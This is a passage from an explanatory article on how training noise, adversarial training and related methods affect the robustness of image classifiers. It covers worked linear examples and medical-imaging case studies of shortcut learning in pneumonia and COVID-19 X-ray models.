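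But noise removes the faintest feature even though all three predict the label perfectly. The penalty depends on how large a feature is compared with the noise, not on whether it is misleading. A faint texture that really distinguishes two diseases would lose its influence just as meaningless static would. A large pattern that matches the label only by accident, such as a bright marker in the corner of the picture, would keep 99% of its influence.

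### Why ten thousand faint features survive

Weak features can still be useful despite noise if there are enough of them. In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 weak features had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Their average had the right sign 99.87% of the time until an attacker moved each feature by 0.06.

Suppose training adds noise of standard deviation s to every weak feature. The average keeps its mean of 0.03, and its standard deviation becomes √(1 + s²)/100. With s = 0.06, the size of the attack, the standard deviation rises by less than 0.2%, so training would barely change the model. The average's accuracy falls to 95%, the same as the single strong feature's, only when s reaches about 1.5, which is 25 times the attacker's shift.

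Even then the model is vulnerable, because it can still combine both kinds of evidence. If it combines them optimally for data with that much noise, its accuracy under attack is only about 8%. The noise has to reach about 3, or 50 times the attacker's shift, before that accuracy passes 90%.

These figures also assume that no noise is added to the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. Ordinary noise training adds the same amount of noise to every feature. Noise of 1.5 on the strong feature would cut its accuracy from 95% to about 72%, and the average of the weak features would remain more accurate at every level of noise.

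The reason, as before, is that random shifts largely cancel and an attacker's add up. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, noise of standard deviation η typically moves the output by η√(Σwᵢ²), while an attacker who can move every input by ε can move the output by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Spreading a fixed total weight over 10,000 inputs instead of putting it all on one cuts the effect of noise a hundredfold but leaves the effect of the attack unchanged. The noise penalty can therefore push a model toward the solution that is easiest to attack.

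Adversarial training penalises the sum that the attacker exploits. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* proves this for a standard linear classifier and weak features slightly stronger than these, with means of at least 0.04. In that setting, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs but less than 1% on attacked ones. Adversarial training gives the same accuracy on both, equal to that of the strong feature alone.

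*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues, supports the same conclusion from a different direction. For a linear model, the distance d from an image to the nearest error follows from the error rate μ in noise of standard deviation σ:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Ford and his co-authors found that real networks came close to matching this formula.

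The error rate in that noise would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million to push the nearest error out to 0.5, the length of the larger attack in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. Random noise will almost never produce such an error during training, so the loss contains almost nothing that would correct it. Adversarial training finds the error by searching for it. In Ford and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network departed furthest from the formula, with its errors further away than its performance in noise predicted.

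### Corrupted photographs

Noise training does better when the changes are random too. Ford and his co-authors tested it on the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. For each training image they drew a noise level at random, up to a maximum of 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the five levels:

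| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Motion blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 81.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Overall, noise training did slightly better than adversarial training, and it did far better on shot noise, a grain like that in photos taken in poor light. But it made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training. Guessing would get 10%. Raising the maximum noise level to 0.4 lowered the overall score to 74.7%, below the score for ordinary training.

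Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, which makes every feature fainter. A network that has learned to ignore faint features may then ignore ones it needs, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

The protection can also be narrow. On ImageNet, a network trained with noise scored 57% on images with the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% on the benchmark's published copies of such images. Those copies had also gone through JPEG compression, which changes the noise in a way people can hardly see. Even when the noise matched the training noise, good performance on the training images didn't guarantee good performance on new ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained at a noise level of 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

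Noise training also made the networks moderately more robust to PGD, but adversarial training helped more. Robustness to attacks does not always bring robustness to random noise. One adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, resisted small attacks but did worse than an ordinary network when random pixels turned black (27.5% accuracy versus 81.4%). It appears to have learned to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

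Data augmentation adds altered images to the training set. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruption.

### Alternating clean and noisy training

A network that trains only on noisy images may lose details that it could safely use. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, instead alternate between clean and noisy images. In their main experiments, the network makes one pass through noisy images for every five passes through clean ones. They also shrink the parameter updates during noisy passes to 40% of the size of recent clean updates, so that noise does not undo what the network has learned.

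They tried Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, interleaved Gaussian noise reduced the error from 25.7% to 24.9% on clean images and from 52.6% to 47.5% on corrupted images. The error on corrupted images also fell, from 47.1% to 43.2%, when they excluded the noise corruptions, which training on noisy images would be expected to help with.

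AugMix, an existing method that mixes several versions of each training image, altered in ways that resemble real damage, reduced error on corrupted images far more than noise alone did. It brought the error down to 36.9%, and adding interleaved Gaussian noise lowered it to 35.3%.

Interleaved noise also helped under distribution shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, it lowered the error of a transformer from 55.9% to 53.8%. A transformer splits the image into patches and learns which ones to combine. Gaussian noise generally worked best for the transformer, while impulse noise worked better for a convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas. Some combinations increased error. For example, when the CNN was already trained on images with random squares cut out, interleaved Gaussian noise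 raised its error on ImageNet-R from 61.6% to 62.5%.

The improvement on clean images depends on the limit on noisy updates. Without it, the CIFAR-100 network's error on corrupted images fell to 43.1%, but its error on clean images rose to 27.6%, which is worse than with no noise. These benchmarks contain corruptions that occur by chance and unusual pictures, so the gains on them are not evidence of resistance to an attacker.

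Wiemann and colleagues describe Gaussian noise as a penalty on the curvature of the loss, while Bishop describes it as a penalty on the slope of the model's output. The two accounts agree for squared error, because the second derivative of the loss is the squared slope of the output plus the same (y − t) term that drops out of Bishop's formula.

### Noise shaped like the expected change

The brain's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next, and neurons do not vary independently of one another. This led Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) to ask, in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, whether noise with a similar structure would help an artificial network more than ordinary noise.

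They trained a small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They altered the training images, for instance with an attack or blur, and recorded how the activity in the second layer changed. From these changes they calculated a covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Finally, they injected Gaussian noise with that covariance into the second layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered images.

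The table compares this shaped noise with uncorrelated noise whose strength varied from unit to unit, and with independent noise of equal strength on every unit. In each test, all three had the same average strength. Each figure is the mean percentage accuracy over ten runs. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoPGD is an automated version of PGD, and Square uses only the network's outputs.

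| Change to the test images | Shaped noise | Uncorrelated noise | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square attack | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Low contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Equal noise helped against attacks but not against blur, and it worsened results on low-contrast images, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 results. Shaped noise helped in every row. The shape can matter because averaging over noise with covariance C, as in Bishop's derivation, gives the penalty ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (∂y/∂xᵢ)(∂y/∂xⱼ), which falls most heavily on slopes in the directions where the noise is strongest. Noise modelled on motion blur therefore makes the later layers less sensitive to the changes that motion blur causes.

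That makes the result weak evidence for randomness as a general remedy, since the useful information comes from altered images that somebody had to supply. Noise modelled on one natural change usually gave little or no protection against another. Noise modelled on one attack, however, often worked against others. Noise modelled on the effect of random pixel noise worked about as well, and obtaining it didn't require running an attack. Against AutoPGD at a strength of 0.18, the pixel-noise version gave 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for noise modelled on AutoPGD itself.

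Adversarial training still protected the network better than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at a strength of 0.1. Plain Gaussian noise on the input was also generally better than shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks. Preble and colleagues kept that input noise on during evaluation, so part of its benefit may come from randomness at prediction time. Stronger shaped noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. Their only other test was on a transformer with CIFAR-10, where shaped noise again helped against PGD.

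Noise can also supplement adversarial training. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) combines Gaussian noise with filters that smooth an image while preserving its edges. Together, they improved robustness by more than the sum of their separate gains. When added to adversarial training, they raised robust accuracy by 0.6% over the previous best result, with about 35% of the training computation.

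### Dropout, weight noise and flat minima

Engineers can also put the noise inside the network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. This reduces overfitting but doesn't favour robust features.

The effect is again easy to calculate in a linear model. Suppose dropout removes each input half the time and doubles it otherwise. An input that normally contributes c to the output now contributes 0 or 2c, which has variance c². If one strong feature supplies the whole output of 1, the variance is 1. If 10,000 weak features contribute 0.0001 each, the total variance is only 0.0001. Dropout therefore favours the weak features, which an attacker can reverse. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows that this kind of noise need not make a model more robust.

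Weight noise shifts the network's parameters at random during training. The same kind of expansion gives a penalty on the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, which favours flat minima, where the loss stays low if the parameters move slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets flat minima more directly by searching for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

Many researchers expect flat minima to work better on new data, and Wiemann and colleagues suggest that interleaved noise helps by moving the network out of sharp ones. In their experiments, SAM's benefits varied. On CIFAR-100, SAM only reduced the error on corrupted images from 52.6% to 52.3%, while interleaved Gaussian noise reduced it to 47.5%. For the ImageNet transformer, SAM reduced this error from 69.5% to 63.9%, more than either kind of interleaved noise did alone.

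A basic objection is that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 1 and 1 give exactly the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the output by 1% in the first version and by 10% in the second. The same function can sit in a flat or a sharp minimum, so flatness measured this way cannot by itself explain how the function treats new inputs. Measuring each change relative to the size of the weight removes this ambiguity. Even then, flatness describes how the model responds to small changes in its parameters, not to the small changes an attacker makes to its input.

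### Wrong labels make attacks easier

When the noise is in the labels instead, a few random mistakes average out if many examples share nearly the same input, and the best model still learns the usual label. But a network that memorises the mistakes can become easy to attack, as Nakkiran showed with black and white images. It may still do well on ordinary test images, which theorists call benign overfitting.

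Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that a small share of wrong labels can make any model that fits all its training labels vulnerable to attack. Suppose the images fall into ten equally common groups, each belonging to a single class and so compact that an attacker can turn any image in a group into any other. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that about 5,300 training examples, roughly 53 of them mislabelled, will include a mislabelled one in every group. The model gives the wrong answer on each mislabelled example, so an attacker can make it misclassify any image by changing that image into a mislabelled one from the same group.

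One experiment tested the idea with two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1. The 4,000 training images were copies of these two pictures with Gaussian noise added, some with flipped labels. When the noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and both the test error and the error under attack stayed low. With stronger noise, the network used the random details of each copy to fit every label. For some proportions of wrong labels, the test error stayed close to zero while the error under attack rose sharply.

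As with Nakkiran's images, the random noise stayed fixed throughout training, so it gave the network more to memorise. Bishop's result concerns noise that changes each time an image is used, which makes individual examples harder to memorise.

The network learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. After 20 training steps, it separated the two digits well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. After 160 steps, it had fitted them all, and far more attacks succeeded. Most of the successful adversarial examples at that point lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Stopping training early therefore prevented part of the damage caused by the wrong labels.

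Adversarial training also discourages memorisation, though perhaps less than Sanyal and colleagues suggest. They randomised 15% of the labels in MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had randomised labels. But if they used all 60,000 MNIST training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

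Adversarial training can also prevent a network from learning correct but unusual examples, such as a rare kind of cat, because a single odd picture looks much like a labelling mistake. Sanyal and colleagues see this as one reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. They found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and warn that someone could add more to a dataset to make models trained on it easier to attack, without visibly lowering test accuracy. Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a classifier robust, because training on correct labels can still produce a boundary too close to the data.

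## Chest X-ray models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

A classifier can also fail without being attacked, just because a different hospital starts using it. With chest X-rays, the usual cause is a shortcut, a pattern that happens to predict the label in the training data but stops doing so when circumstances change. Many shortcuts are easy for people to see, unlike non-robust features, which are usually too faint to notice.

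Chest drains are a typical example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube that lets the trapped air out, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who measured their network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, which come from the patients who still need a diagnosis.

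*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other medical shortcuts, including the make of an MRI scanner and surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin. Some, such as traces of a patient's age, sex or race, are invisible to people.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether models trained to detect pneumonia still work on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the models on NIH images, Mount Sinai images, or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

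| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had a much higher AUC than the others, 0.931, but its test set mixed images from the two hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The mixed score can exceed both because it also depends on comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where pneumonia rates were very different. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

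Suppose someone randomly picks one image with pneumonia and one without from the mixed test set. About 73% of the time, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gets all of those pairs right. In nearly all the other pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule gets half of them right by chance. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

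A network trained to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, since each hospital has its own style. But the network didn't need the token, because an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave traces like this across the whole image.

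Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use this information by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
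| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the diagnosis was tied to the hospital, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The balanced set gave the lowest score at the training hospitals, but that was the only score that predicted the Indiana result well. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about ±0.09 and the order within that column is unreliable. The drop from the training hospitals to Indiana was still statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

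Building a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the make of scanner was weak evidence of disease.

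### COVID-19 models trained on separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Images from COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in the University of Washington Allen School's account of the research (2021).

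In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images, all without COVID-19, with 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Their second dataset seemed safer because its negative images, from the PadChest collection, and its positive images, from BIMCV-COVID-19+, all came from the Valencia region of Spain.

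DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the second dataset. For models trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost about 47% of their advantage over guessing in the first test and about 60% in the second. Choosing both halves of the second dataset from one region had not removed the shortcuts. For example, 58% of the BIMCV images but only 5% of the PadChest ones were front-to-back views, in which the X-ray beam enters through the chest. Hospitals often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand.

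The drop alone doesn't prove that the models used shortcuts, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, including a linear rule that used fixed features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The drop remained when the researchers counted a case as positive only if a radiologist also saw signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for the shortcuts directly. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced the model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted left-right markers, and also picked out image edges and the diaphragm. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about one half. It cut the odds for the positive X-ray by a factor of about 280, although the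 estimated probability stayed near 99%. Hardly any of the 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use it without losing accuracy at the second one. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

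Other tests of COVID-19 models had similar results. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) ran COVID-Net, a popular early model, on two American collections of X-rays from before the pandemic. The model classified 55.3% of the images in one collection, CheXpert, as COVID-19, and 23.4% in the other. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three models that had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, an open collection, and found that they could not separate the classes in realistic hospital data. According to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

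Some models also work on images from other sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the training hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. Its score on the training hospital system's images was far below the 0.99 that the failed models reached on data from their own sources. A very high score on a subtle disease can therefore be a sign that the data contain a shortcut.

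### Training with four kinds of noise

If a shortcut is as faint as a difference in sharpness or compression, random noise might hide it. Mai and Hall (2025) tested this in *Noise Injection* with a classifier that distinguishes COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They trained it on only 509 images, because hospitals often have little data to share. The 245 COVID-19 images came from BIMCV and the 264 pneumonia images from PadChest, the same two Spanish collections that DeGrave and colleagues used in their second dataset.

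They first cropped each image to the chest, which removes many of the markers near the edges. They then passed the cropped image through ResNet-50, a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. They froze this network's parameters and trained only a small classifier on top of it, with about 174,000 parameters.

In each pass through the training data, they randomly added four kinds of noise. The Gaussian noise typically shifted each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Speckle noise is similar but stronger in bright areas. Poisson noise imitates the random variation in how many X-ray photons reach each part of the detector. Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, affected 5% of the pixels. Because the main network was frozen, training with noise could only change how much weight the final classifier gave to existing features. A feature that fluctuates a lot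 when noise is present becomes less useful and tends to get less weight.

Mai and Hall repeated the experiment with three other pairs of collections, including one from Germany. For each pair, they tested on new images from the same sources and on images from other sources, and averaged the results over 31 training runs.

| COVID-19 source and pneumonia source | AUC, familiar sources, no noise | AUC, familiar sources, with noise | AUC, new sources, no noise | AUC, new sources, with noise |
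|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV and PadChest (main test) | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| German collection and NIH | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 |
| German collection and PadChest | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 |
| BIMCV and NIH | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 |

Noise raised the AUC on new sources for every pair, by 0.027 to 0.052. This is evidence that noise can reduce dependence on the training hospitals. In the main test, the absolute gap between familiar and new sources fell from 0.060 to 0.021, and accuracy on new sources rose from 71.4% to 79.2%.

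The performance gap between familiar and new sources is a poor measure of success, though, because it also shrinks when the classifier gets worse on familiar sources. For BIMCV and NIH, the gap fell from 0.233 to 0.077, but about two-thirds of the drop came from lower performance on familiar sources. In the main test, the noisy classifier did better on new sources than on familiar ones, so the new images may have been easier to classify. The gap in recognising COVID-19 widened from 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points, mainly because the classifier recognised fewer COVID-19 cases from the familiar source.

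Noise helped little when the two training sources were very different. After training on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images, the classifier recognised only 12% of COVID-19 cases from new sources, with or without noise, and labelled nearly all the rest as pneumonia. Mai and Hall suggest that models may still rely on shortcuts when the sources differ this much.

The study has other limits. The main home test contained only 97 images, 38 of them with COVID-19. Repeating the training 31 times shows how much the results depend on chance during training, but not how they would change with other hospitals. The study also gives no separate results for the four kinds of noise. In the main test, each outside collection supplied only one of the two diagnoses, so differences between collections could still have helped the classifier. Even without noise, the classifier had an AUC of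 0.827 on new sources, well above the 0.70 that DeGrave and colleagues found with the same two training collections. Cropping may explain part of this difference, although the task, the amount of data and the outside test sets also differed.

### When noise strengthens a shortcut

In other cases, noise makes a shortcut more influential. Suppose a linear model has two inputs and a label y that is +1 for disease and −1 for no disease. The first input, x₁, is the true sign of the disease and always equals y. The second input, x₂, is a shortcut, such as a bright marker. It is larger but less reliable, equal to 5y in 90% of cases and −5y in the other 10%.

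The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and least squares finds the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the output and y. Without noise, the best weights are (1, 0), so the model does not use the shortcut and makes no errors.

Now add independent noise of variance v to both inputs during training. As in Bishop's analysis, this adds a penalty on the slopes, which for a linear model is v(w₁² + w₂²). The average of x₁x₂ is 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4, and so is the average of x₂y. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

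(1 + v)w₁ + 4w₂ = 1

4w₁ + (25 + v)w₂ = 4

Their solution is

w₁ = (9 + v)/(9 + 26v + v²), w₂ = 4v/(9 + 26v + v²)

The table gives the model's output for clean images of patients with the disease. A positive output is correct.

| Noise variance in training | Weight on the true sign | Weight on the shortcut | Output when the shortcut agrees | Output when the shortcut disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
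| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.034 | 0.956 | 0.612 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.833 | −0.278 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.593 | −0.491 |

Without noise, the model makes no errors. With a noise variance of 1, it misclassifies every patient whose shortcut disagrees with the label, which is 10% of patients. These errors appear once the variance exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47. At a hospital where the marker has no connection with the disease, the error rate would be 50%.

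The noise causes this because it hides the true sign more than the shortcut. With noise of variance 1, the true sign, which has size 1, matches the label only 84% of the time. The shortcut has size 5, so the noise almost never reverses it, and it still matches the label 90% of the time. This makes the shortcut better evidence in the noisy data, so training finds a rule that works well on those data but badly on clean images.

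This is the same selection by size as in the one-input model, but with different sizes it protects the model instead. Suppose the true sign has size 5 but matches the label only 90% of the time, because some patients without the disease show it and some with the disease don't. Suppose image compression also leaves a faint trace of size 0.1 that always matches the label in the training data. Least squares without noise gives the true sign a weight of 0 and the trace a weight of 10. Adding noise of variance 1 changes the weights to 0.153 and 0.038. At a new hospital where the trace is random, the model trained without noise is right half the time, while the one trained with noise is right 90% of the time.

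Faint traces like this could explain Mai and Hall's gains if they made up many of the shortcuts in the cropped images, but the experiment does not identify the features involved. A chest drain next to a barely visible pneumothorax is closer to the first example, where noise makes things worse.

### Why networks favour simple shortcuts

In the first example, a model trained without noise eventually stops relying on the shortcut, but engineers often end training before then. Suppose both weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its input varies with the label, which is 1 for the true sign and 4 for the shortcut. The shortcut is also five times larger, so after that step it contributes 20 times as much to the output as the true sign does. If the step size is chosen to fit the most prominent pattern in a single step, the model needs about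 40 steps before it correctly classifies the cases where the true sign and the shortcut disagree.

Early stopping limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can preserve a shortcut. Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues, and Mai and Hall all used performance on held-out images from the training sources to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep. A shortcut still works on those images, so this check gives no reason to keep training.

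If the shortcut matches the label every time, further training doesn't help either, because any weights with w₁ + 5w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, training reaches (0.038, 0.192), and the shortcut supplies 96% of the output. Adding noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the shortcut's share stays at 96%. This is a small example of worst-case confounding, where the shortcut is both larger and perfectly predictive, and noise doesn't shift the model toward the disease.

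Deep networks have a broader tendency, called simplicity bias, to learn simple patterns first, and they may then ignore complex ones that predict the label just as well. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy dropped to about chance when the digit was randomized.

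A hospital's marker is like the digit in that experiment. It has nearly the same shape and position in every image, while pneumonia can appear as a vague cloudiness in different parts of either lung. Once a network classifies most training images correctly from the marker, its loss is low, so further training does little to teach it the harder pattern. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* similarly notes that small differences between datasets can be more obvious to a model than the signs of infection.

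### Remedies that use knowledge of the shortcut

Engineers who know what the shortcut is can make it useless as evidence. One method is to balance the groups, by choosing or reweighting the training examples so that the shortcut is equally common with and without the disease. In the two-input example, the shortcut would then match the label half the time, and the averages of x₁x₂ and x₂y would both be zero. With noise of variance 1, the best weights would be (0.5, 0). The noise that caused the earlier failure still shrinks the true sign's weight, but on clean images the model's output always has the same sign as the label, so it makes no errors.

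Zech and colleagues balanced one dataset so that the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals. The network could still recognise the hospital, but this no longer helped it predict pneumonia, and it performed about equally well on X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana.

Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a standard test for these remedies. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds and asked models to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right about 95% of the time on similar images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles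 worst.

Balancing can waste a lot of data. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show waterbirds on land. Cutting each of the four groups to that size leaves 224 images. Sagawa and colleagues instead kept all the images and changed the training objective to give the most weight to the group with the highest loss.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network normally, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer on a small dataset in which all four groups were equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% to about 93%. The original network had evidently learned useful features of the birds but gave the background too much weight.

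Like Kirichenko and colleagues, Mai and Hall trained only the top of a frozen network, but they added noise instead of balancing the groups. Balancing reduces the weight of the background because it no longer predicts the label, whereas noise reduces the weight of whatever it disturbs most, which might be the background or the bird. However, noise needs no group labels, which is its main practical advantage.

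Retraining the last layer can only help if the earlier layers still represent the disease separately from the shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites work by Boland and colleagues in which the type of shortcut affected which layers of a network it appeared in. Faint noise spread across the whole image appeared in the early layers, while a small red square appeared in the later ones. So noise can itself become a shortcut, for instance if one hospital's images are grainier than another's.

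These methods also need examples that break the association. In worst-case confounding, every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, so there are no such examples. Janizek told the Allen School that techniques for weaker associations do not work in this situation. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help either, since each new positive image also carries the marks of its source. He and DeGrave told Physics World that every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative images.

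A model can learn to disregard a known shortcut if the dataset contains exceptions to it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to be insensitive to whether the beam entered from the front or the back. The adversary is a second model trained to detect the beam's direction, and the classifier learns to make it fail. This method differs from adversarial training on perturbed images. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one and than earlier methods for handling such shortcuts.

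*RoentMod* (2025) describes a way to create the missing examples with a generative model that edits real chest X-rays, for example by adding signs of a disease while leaving the rest of the anatomy in place. Training on real and edited X-rays together reduced the use of shortcuts and improved performance on two familiar collections and two outside ones. The edits give the model information that random noise doesn't, because they change the disease while the scanner and the markings stay the same.

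## Randomness at prediction time: proofs and broken defences

Engineers can add noise after training, each time the model makes a prediction. Some defences take a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and their robustness can be proved mathematically. Others run the model once on a randomly altered input and rely on the attacker not being able to predict the alteration. Researchers have broken many of these single-pass defences.

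### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, the computer makes many copies of it and adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in every copy. It then runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. With unlimited copies, the vote shares settle at fixed probabilities, so the smoothed classifier g always gives the same answer for the same image:

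g(x) = the class c for which f(x + ε) = c is most probable, where ε is the noise

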